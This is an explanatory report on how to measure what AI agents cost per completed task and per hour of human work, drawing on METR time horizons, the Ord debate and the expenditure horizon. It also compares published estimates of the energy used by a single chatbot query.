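Comparisons within one version are safer, and they show no common trend in cost from one release to the next. In September, Fable 5.1 at max effort cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Anthropic had cut the price of cached tokens by three-quarters, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Anthropic says work on Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less than on Opus 5 because its tokens are cheaper and it uses fewer of them. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher.

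All of these are costs per attempt. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 4.6* defines cost per task as a weighted average of token costs and doesn't divide it by a success rate. Readers can't do this themselves, because the index score combines several kinds of marks and isn't a success rate.

### Cost per completed task is a curve

Martin recommends that developers measure cost and performance on their own task at several effort levels, because the trade-off differs widely between tasks. Two of his examples, FrontierCode Diamond (50 very hard coding tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), show the difference. The last column below divides cost by score, on the assumption that the score is the share of tasks the model got right.

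| Test and model | Effort | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 | Low | $5.35 | 11.5% | $46.52 |
| | Max | $19.00 | 30.9% | $61.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | Low | $0.30 | 53% | $0.57 |
| | Max | $2.23 | 61% | $3.66 |

On the coding tasks, each additional success at max effort costs about $70, or 1.5 times the average at low effort. On the exam, each additional correct answer costs about $24, or more than 40 times the average at low effort. Max effort may well be worth paying for when a buyer needs hard code repaired, but probably not for ordinary factual questions.

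An agent's success rate is therefore a function of what it may spend, and so is the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task at budget *x* = average spending per attempt at budget *x* ÷ success rate at budget *x*

A larger budget lowers the cost per completed task only if the success rate rises by a larger factor than average spending. On FrontierCode Diamond, spending rose 3.6-fold and the success rate 2.7-fold, so each success cost more.

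The model that looks cheaper can also change with the budget, because the curves of two models can cross. Suppose an old model completes 40% of tasks with $1 per attempt and 45% with $10, while a new one completes 20% with $1 and 80% with $10. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a completed task at the $1 limit costs $2.50 with the old model and $5 with the new one. At the $10 limit, it costs $22.22 with the old model and $12.50 with the new one. A forecaster who always tested with $1 would conclude that the cost of a completed task had doubled.

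*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured such curves in tokens instead of dollars. It covered up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 made ten attempts at each task, with far larger token budgets than most evaluations allow. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and in half the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. Its last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase.

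| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
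| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. But TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because the increase in budget was small. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. These estimates are rough, since the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems and TerminalBench's rate comes from a narrow range of budgets.

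A token budget is a maximum, and most attempts use much less. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models learned whether their answers were correct, only 0.3% of attempts used all 30 million tokens. Nearly doubling the limit barely improved results in that setting, but it can't have added much to the average cost.

Newer models did better mainly because they solved tasks that older ones couldn't and succeeded more often on tasks that older ones could already do. The first improvement appeared on all six benchmarks that the researchers analysed task by task, and the second on five. Newer models used fewer output tokens per solution on only four. Even on those four, a buyer's bill may not have fallen by the same proportion, because input makes up much of an agent's cost. For tasks that older models could already do, paying for fewer failed attempts is the more dependable saving.

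McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same budgets over a wide range, because a single small budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding that the more expensive of an agent's attempts at the same task were hardly more successful than the cheaper ones. Bai and colleagues compared attempts that were all equally free to spend, and the expensive ones were often those in which the agent was stuck and kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Their result is a good reason to look for ways to detect a stuck agent, but we can't infer from it how the success rate would change if every attempt had to stop earlier.

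### What a cost-per-task figure has to disclose

On Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, one row of the *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists the benchmark (CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research), the agent software (Claude Code), the accuracy (77.78%) and the cost ($87.16). To calculate the cost per completed task, a reader also needs to know that the $87.16 covers all 45 tasks in the benchmark. The agent completed 35 of them, so the cost was $2.49 per completed task.

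The task set matters most, because costs differ widely between kinds of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Opus 5 at $17.79 per task on a benchmark of long office projects. The same model cost $2.34 per task on the early September Intelligence Index.

The definition of success can change the cost per completed task, even for the same runs. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gave a success rate 1.71 times the rate for first submissions alone. A customer without an answer key would get fewer successes for the same money.

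Readers also need to know the token, time and effort limits, how many attempts the agent had at each task, and whether the total includes failed and timed-out runs.

Cost figures need as much detail about the agent software and its settings as about the model. Martin reports that an automatic audit cut the cost of running four benchmarks by 24% to 73% on the same model, with little or no change in scores. The largest saving came from caching on a retail customer service benchmark, and the smallest was on SWE-bench Verified, where the software already used caching. Anthropic sells the model and wrote the audit tool, so these may be favourable cases. Still, a reader could mistake savings of this size for a year of progress if a cost series didn't record the settings.

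A complete cost statement can be short, as in this example: Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, in a named version of an agent, attempted 500 software repairs once each, with a limit of $10 per attempt. Of these repairs, 300 passed the projects' own tests, and nobody checked the results by hand. The 500 attempts cost $1,500 in total, or $5 per completed task.

Human review can cost more than the tokens. In the bug-fixing example, a completed task cost $13.01 in tokens at a 25% success rate. If a developer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each of the four attempts, the total rises to about $53. If automatic tests reject the three failures first, the developer reviews only one attempt, and the total is about $23.

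## Do agents cost more per hour of human work as their tasks get longer?

Cost per completed task is comparable across years only if the tasks stay the same size, and people keep giving agents larger ones. Suppose it costs $1 this year for an agent to do a job that would take a person half an hour, and $4 next year for it to do one that would take a person four hours. The cost per task has quadrupled, but the cost per hour of human work has fallen from $2 to $1.

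The correction is to divide by the time a person would need for the same task:

cost per hour of human work = cost per task ÷ hours a person needs for it

cost ratio = cost per hour of human work ÷ the person's hourly rate

If a software engineer charges $120 an hour, the agent's cost ratio in this example falls from 1.7% to 0.8%.

### How long is a task?

Most of the evidence relies on METR's measurements of how long its test tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used these times to define an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it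 has no reliable times, it uses estimates instead. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is 50%, because the right-hand side is zero when *t* equals *h*.

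Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

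Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3× a year. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, or about 11× a year. At that pace, the cost of a task at the horizon could rise elevenfold in a year even if agents cost no more per hour of human work.

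The human times are the weak part of the calculation. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, as a new freelancer would, and an employee who knows the code may be much faster. If an agent spends $3 on a task that takes a freelancer an hour at $120, its cost ratio is 2.5%. If an employee at the same hourly rate needs 20 minutes, the ratio is 7.5%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much uncertainty in these times matters. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, which would lower any hourly cost calculated from them by 22–32%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates of the trend in hourly cost are therefore more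 reliable than estimates of its level.

An hour of human time also doesn't represent the same difficulty at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent's spending follows difficulty, its cost per hour of human work would drop nearly tenfold between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks. A cost series that starts with early models may include that drop, which can't happen again.

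Current models are also nearing the limit of what these tests can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute, which METR quotes, had to limit attempts to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate horizons.

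### Lines of constant hourly cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the best agents were becoming less competitive with people as the agents' time horizons grew. If costs rose faster than time horizons, METR's trend would show what agents could do regardless of price, and practical use would fall further behind that trend.

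To answer the question, Ord used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that plots, on logarithmic axes, the time horizon each model reaches against the budget for a task. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR runs its agents until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, to find how high the plateau is rather than where it begins.

An agent that costs *r* dollars per hour of human work reaches a horizon of *h* = *c* ÷ *r* with a budget of *c*, so

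log *h* = log *c* − log *r*

A constant hourly cost appears on the chart as a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line of this kind that just touches the model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, and the model's hourly cost is lowest there. At this point, 1% more money buys a 1% longer horizon. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget, so the hourly cost rises.

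Ord also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth and a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by 1%. Doubling the budget there would lengthen the horizon by about 7% and raise the hourly cost by 87%. He acknowledges that choosing a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

(Ord equates the sweet spot with the onset of diminishing returns, which is slightly wrong. An extra dollar starts to buy less before the average cost per hour reaches its minimum. The figures he reads off the chart don't depend on this.)

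At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents per hour of human work, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40, for o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 fails half the time. Tasks of that length cost $525 each, or $350 an hour, which is nearly three times the human rate.

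Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that METR's trend is partly driven by unsustainable growth in spending on computation, and that real-world use will lag further and further behind it. A forecaster would then have to add a waiting time to every date on the trend line. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 5–10× a year, o3 would take six to eight months to drop from $350 an hour to the human rate of $120. The wait would lengthen only if each new generation of models started further above the human rate.

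Ord was cautious about the data. METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an older model, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If the true costs were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24 an hour on two-hour tasks, both well below the human rate. Some curves also jump at the end because some models don't submit an answer until their budget has almost run out. Ord told a reader who questioned the analysis that it used only a subset of METR's data, which was enough to raise the question and show what an answer might look like, but not to settle it.

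### A reply based on individual runs

A 2026 reply to Ord examined this question using METR's public records of individual runs. For each model, it selected tasks near the model's 50% horizon that the model had completed, estimated the cost of the tokens, and divided that by what a person would have cost. The median ratio was roughly 3% for the latest models in the data, or about $3.60 an hour if a person costs $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons rose from minutes to hours.

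The author also asked what would happen if companies refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human cost. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a successful run stays under the spending cap ≥ 50%

This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost. Those two rates correspond to 16× and 12× growth per year. A strict cap shortens the horizon at any given date. But if it halves the horizon, the capped trend is only about three months behind the uncapped one, and the gap widens slowly if at all.

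The author attributes Ord's much higher costs to how Ord calculated them. METR's chart shows what a model achieves if every task has the same maximum budget and any run that exceeds it counts as a failure. Ord divided that maximum by the 50% horizon. But the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and successes on tasks much longer than the horizon raise it. The budget has to be large enough for those successes, although most tasks use far less.

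Suppose an agent always spends $2 per hour of human work and completes some eight-hour tasks, at $16 each. With a limit of $4 per task, every task longer than two hours counts as a failure, and the fitted horizon might be 1.5 hours. With a limit of $16, the successes on long tasks count, and the horizon might rise to 2 hours. Dividing $16 by 2 hours gives $8 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

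GPT-5's runs fit this explanation. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the spending limit exceeded $10 per task. As the limit rose above $10, the horizon grew mainly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it can create a false trend in hourly costs in addition to overstating them.

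The criticism is convincing because a buyer pays for what an agent spends, which is usually far below the limit. The author thanks Ord for comments on a draft but doesn't say whether Ord accepted the criticism.

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, which tend to cost less. At the 50% horizon, there is one failure for each success on average, so the ratio is 6% if failures cost the same as successes. A failure would have to cost about 32 times as much as a success for a completed task to cost as much as a person's work. Including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models. However, a median can be well below the average when a few runs are expensive. If nine runs in ten cost 3% of the human cost and the tenth costs 100%, the median is 3%, but the buyer pays 12.7% on average.

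The cost of each run is also an estimate. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the author multiplied it by the simple average of input and output prices. This method can greatly overestimate the cost of an agent that mostly rereads cached text. The 40-round bug fix described earlier cost $2.75 on Claude Fable 5.2, but this method would put it at about $66. The author checked the estimates against a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found them reasonable, so the error in these data may be much smaller. Any such error would inflate the cost of long runs most, so it is more likely to create a false upward trend than to hide a real one.

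METR also ran different models in different agent software, which makes their costs hard to compare. The author argues that the software would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend. Changes that large are possible, since the audits that Martin reported cut the cost of running one benchmark on the same model by a factor of 3.7. A doubling of the cost ratio could therefore go unnoticed in this comparison. Software differences seem much less likely to hide a rise large enough to make agents as expensive as people.

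The 3% leaves out human checking, which could matter more than any of these. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt at a two-hour task, and half the attempts fail. Each completed task then takes two attempts on average, so review adds 30 minutes, or 25% of the human cost, to the 6% for tokens. METR's tasks are scored automatically, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, so the cost ratio in ordinary office work is probably higher.

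### Larger tasks and larger budgets

An agent's bill can rise because it does larger tasks or because it spends more on tasks of the same size. Ryan Greenblatt separated the two causes in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. They appear as separate factors in

cost of a task at the horizon = cost ratio × hourly wage × time horizon

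If a person earns $120 an hour and an agent with a one-hour horizon has a cost ratio of 3%, the agent costs $3.60 per task. The cost per task rises to $57.60 if the horizon grows to 16 hours at the same ratio, or if the horizon stays at one hour and the ratio rises to 48%. Growth from longer tasks can continue for as long as models improve, because a person would also charge 16 times as much for the 16-hour task. But the cost ratio can double only once more before the agent costs as much as the person.

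Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second kind. He expects an agent's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to its budget at first, as a person's does, and then to level off. Better models mainly extend the range of budgets over which growth stays proportional. He illustrated this with invented data and only suspected that it described progress in 2025, but the flat cost ratios in METR's runs support his view.

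Spending more per task can still make some abilities available sooner. Greenblatt gives the example of a domain in which eight times the computation doubles the horizon. At that rate, raising spending from 3% of the human cost to 100%, a 33-fold increase, would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long. If horizons double every three months anyway, a firm willing to pay the full human cost would be about five months ahead of one that pays 3%.

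Cheaper tokens do surprisingly little for tasks far beyond the horizon, because most attempts fail. Suppose the chance of success halves with each additional horizon's length, an attempt costs 3% of the human cost, and failed attempts can simply start again. Then

cost ratio per completed task = 3% × 2^(*t*/*h*)

The agent costs 6% as much as a person at its horizon and 96% as much at five times the horizon, so it breaks even at about five horizons. Cutting token prices by 90% would move the break-even point only to 8.4 horizons, while doubling the model's horizon would move it to the equivalent of ten current horizons. One reanalysis, which Ord thinks is probably right, found that success falls more slowly on long tasks, which puts the break-even point at about 15 horizons. The estimates of five and 15 horizons are both optimistic if some tasks fail on every attempt, as about a third did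 for GPT-5 near its horizon.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, a measure of how much money an agent can usefully spend on one problem. It is the budget at which the agent achieves the same improvement as a person with the same money. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

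To estimate the cost of making progress with human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model that examined the code changes estimated 10 hours per 1% across the contest. METR raised this to 16 because the model's estimates for the six records had been too low. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

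METR then ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. They started from the 78th record, with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each for tokens and computation. When a model reported progress, METR reran its solution to rule out lucky timings. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no progress, and the other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's about 1%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%.

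The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people needed $1,000 instead of $2,500 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink by a factor of 27. The adjustment from 10 hours to 16 is also uncertain, and its 95% interval corresponds to roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The horizons also include some gains that would be rejected in the contest, whose maintainer considered about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's good enough to merge.

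An agent can have both a cost ratio of 3% and an expenditure horizon of $3,300, though the two figures seem to conflict. For example, a hypothetical agent might find a 1% improvement for $75 and then nothing more. If a person would need $2,500 to get the same gain, the agent's cost ratio for that improvement is 3%. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because that is how much a person has to spend to catch up. The cost ratio measures how cheaply the agent does what it can do, while the expenditure horizon also depends on how soon the agent stops finding improvements.

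The tasks also differed. METR's time-horizon tasks define success clearly, so an agent can stop spending once it succeeds. The speedrun has no such endpoint, and people had already found many of the easy improvements before the agents started. Computation for experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in the speedrun, whereas the 3% covers only tokens. METR left computation out of the human cost, reasoning that contributors had spent only $3,000–4,000 each on it across all their records. It expects that more economical software would make the agents cheaper but not dramatically change their expenditure horizons, because the agents' progress had mostly levelled off.

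A company could split the job between the agent and people. It could spend $75 on the imaginary agent for the first improvement and then hire people, which would save $2,425. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, though harder to estimate.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's test didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models in a related contest to improve the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed.

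| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

After the same 24 hours, the newer models had closed about twice as much of the gap as their predecessors, or more. Fable 5 then doubled its gain over the following week. Both results suggest the newer models would have longer expenditure horizons than the ones METR tested. Calculating those horizons would require an estimate of the human record's cost, which Prime Intellect's comparison doesn't include. If a future model beats people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value, though METR notes that the cost ratio at a fixed score would still be useful.

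## Why do estimates of energy per query disagree?

Published estimates of the energy a chatbot needs for an ordinary text query, meaning one prompt and its reply, range from less than 0.03 watt-hours (Wh) to about 3 Wh. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A reasoning model with a long prompt can use almost 40 Wh. Part of the spread is real, because models and replies differ a lot. The rest comes from which equipment people count and how busy they assume it is.

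A company that runs the servers can measure their electricity use and divide it by the number of prompts they answer. Outsiders have to estimate energy per query from a chip's power draw, its top speed and a guess at what fraction of that speed it reaches in practice.

### Calculating from the outside

The best-known estimate, about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, is a calculation that the researcher Alex de Vries published in 2023. People often quoted it as ten times the energy of a Google search. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* repeated the exercise for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and arrived at 0.3 Wh. The calculation comes down to

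energy per query = power × (2 × active parameters × output tokens) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and 500 output tokens per query, which requires 10^14 operations. An H100 running at 10% of its peak 16-bit speed takes about one second to do them. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip can draw up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that. The query therefore uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh.

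The 10% is a rough guess, which Epoch AI checked against prices. Hosts charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, while renting fully used H100s would have cost about 22 cents. If the hosts made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of peak 8-bit speed, or 13% of peak 16-bit speed. Any profit would mean the chips were busier and used less energy per token. Epoch AI acknowledges that other assumptions about size, utilisation and length could give 0.1 to 4 Wh.

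De Vries relied on an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs that assumed 2,000 output tokens and 175 billion parameters. If energy is proportional to both, those two assumptions explain a factor of 7 in the tenfold gap. Reply length made the largest difference, a factor of 4, because Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens. Even 500 is nearly twice the average in the chat dataset Epoch AI cites. De Vries also assumed older chips and servers running at full rated power.

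Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated energy per query from the measured speed of commercial models instead of counting operations. They assumed that eight users share a server drawing roughly half of its rated 10.2 kilowatts, so each user accounts for about 640 watts, or 710 with the building's overhead. GPT-4o takes about two seconds to reply to a short prompt, which at 710 watts comes to 0.42 Wh.

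If an estimate assumes that a provider always serves eight users at once, slower replies always appear to use more energy. But replies can also be slow because the provider is serving more users at once, which reduces the energy per reply. This may explain why Jegham and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o mini uses as much energy per short query as the larger GPT-4o. They attribute the result to older chips, which they inferred from the model's low speed, but serving more users at once would also make it slow. Equal energy use also seems unlikely because GPT-4o mini's price is less than a tenth of GPT-4o's.

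In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft made the opposite assumption, that servers are always full. They divided the power of a server with eight or ten H100s by the tokens it generates per second in benchmarks with many simultaneous users. They simulated 10,000 queries with varying reply lengths, power and overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 Wh, and half the queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

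### What Google measured

Google is the only large provider to have published a measurement with a detailed method. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines that serve the Gemini app, including those running the small models that sort and route prompts. They divided the energy each model used over at least a day by the number of prompts. By this method, the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, but the figure depends on which energy use is counted.

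| Equipment included | Added (Wh) | Total (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AI chips, average of all data centres | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The first row follows the method of a typical benchmark, which runs chips at high utilisation and counts only the energy the chips use. The full figure is 2.4 times as high, but it still excludes training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

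The word "median" is slightly misleading. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose one model answers 40% of prompts at 0.10 Wh each, a second answers 30% at 0.24 Wh, and a third answers 30% at 2 Wh. Google's method gives 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.71 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts that use a lot of energy distort the mean, and the number of such prompts varies over time. The median is sensible for describing a typical user's prompt, but total electricity equals the mean times the number of prompts, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by Gemini's traffic could badly underestimate what the app uses.

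Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. The 2024 figure must have been about 7.9 Wh, more than twice de Vries's supposedly exaggerated estimate for ChatGPT. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. These multiply to about 32, so they explain almost all of the drop.

The "better models" include smaller ones that Google distilled from larger ones, and the study doesn't report whether replies in the two years were equally long or equally good, so the 33-fold fall is not a fall at fixed capability. Using the median can also exaggerate the fall. In the example above, if the lowest-energy model's share rose from 40% to 51%, the median would drop from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh without any model becoming more efficient. We also can't tell whether Gemini's total electricity use went up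 or down, because Google didn't publish the number of prompts.

It is still good evidence that one company greatly reduced the energy used by a typical prompt on a real product within a year. It is unknown whether the reductions continued. In 2026, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still cited the same two months, with a footnote stating that the figure could change as models and users change and that nobody had independently verified it.

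### The other published figures

In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but said the statement left out a lot. Altman didn't say whether OpenAI had measured or calculated it, or which equipment and models it covered. The figure is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but without those details the similarity only weakly confirms either one, especially since Altman gave an average and Google a median.

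*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a life-cycle study by the French developer Mistral AI, puts a 400-token reply from the company's assistant at 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. These figures include the manufacturing of the servers. The study gives no figure in watt-hours, and we can't reliably convert the grams into one. If all the emissions came from electricity, the reply would have used about 3 Wh on a grid that emits 353 grams per kilowatt-hour, the figure Jegham and colleagues use for OpenAI's data centres, or 20 Wh on a very clean grid that emits 57. Both results are too high, because manufacturing accounts for a significant but unstated part of the emissions.

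Companies' emissions figures aren't directly comparable. Mistral's figure is roughly 35 times Google's 0.03 grams per prompt, but Google lowers its figure to account for the clean energy it buys, while Mistral counts the emissions of the local grid. Google's figure would be about 0.09 grams under Mistral's convention, which would shrink the gap to a factor of 12.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, used 95 joules (0.026 Wh) for an average chat reply on a single B200, counting only the energy used by the chip. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This is twice Epoch AI's 2025 figure, but it includes a share of the energy for developing the model, so the increase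 doesn't show that chatbots have become less efficient.

| Estimate | Query | Method | What it covers | Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2,000 output tokens | Calculated | Server at full rated power | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-4o, 500 output tokens | Calculated | Server and building | 0.3 |
| Jegham and colleagues, May 2025 | GPT-4o, 300 output tokens | Calculated from measured speed | Server and building, no idle machines | 0.42 |
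| Altman, June 2025 | Average ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Mistral AI, July 2025 | Le Chat, 400-token reply | Life-cycle study | Includes manufacturing | Not given |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | Measured on live traffic | Server, idle machines and building | 0.24 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, September 2025 | Large open models, about 300 output tokens | Calculated from benchmarked speed | Server and building, no idle machines | 0.31 |
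| Chung, Wu and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen 3 32B, 627 output tokens | Measured in a test | Chip only | 0.026 |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 100-word message to a free chatbot | Estimated | Includes a share of development | 0.6 |

Six of the eight figures in watt-hours lie between 0.24 and 0.6 Wh. They describe different models and replies, and some of their differences may cancel out, so this range doesn't show that the estimates agree to within a factor of 2.5.

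### How much each choice matters

**Measurement boundary.** Google's figures imply that counting the whole data centre instead of only the chips multiplies the energy by 1.72. Journalists at MIT Technology Review doubled chip measurements to cover the rest, which is close to Google's factor. A difference in boundary therefore can't explain a tenfold disagreement. Using a chip's rated maximum power instead of its measured power can add a larger error, since chips seldom draw that much. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates from rated power were nearly always too high, in the worst case by a factor of 4.1.

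**Length and reasoning.** When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median reply from 300 to 5,000 tokens, the median energy per query rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Long inputs also increase energy use. Epoch AI calculates that a GPT-4o query would use about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 Wh with 100,000, though better attention methods would lower both figures. Agents process long inputs over many rounds, so a completed task can use far more energy than any single query described here.

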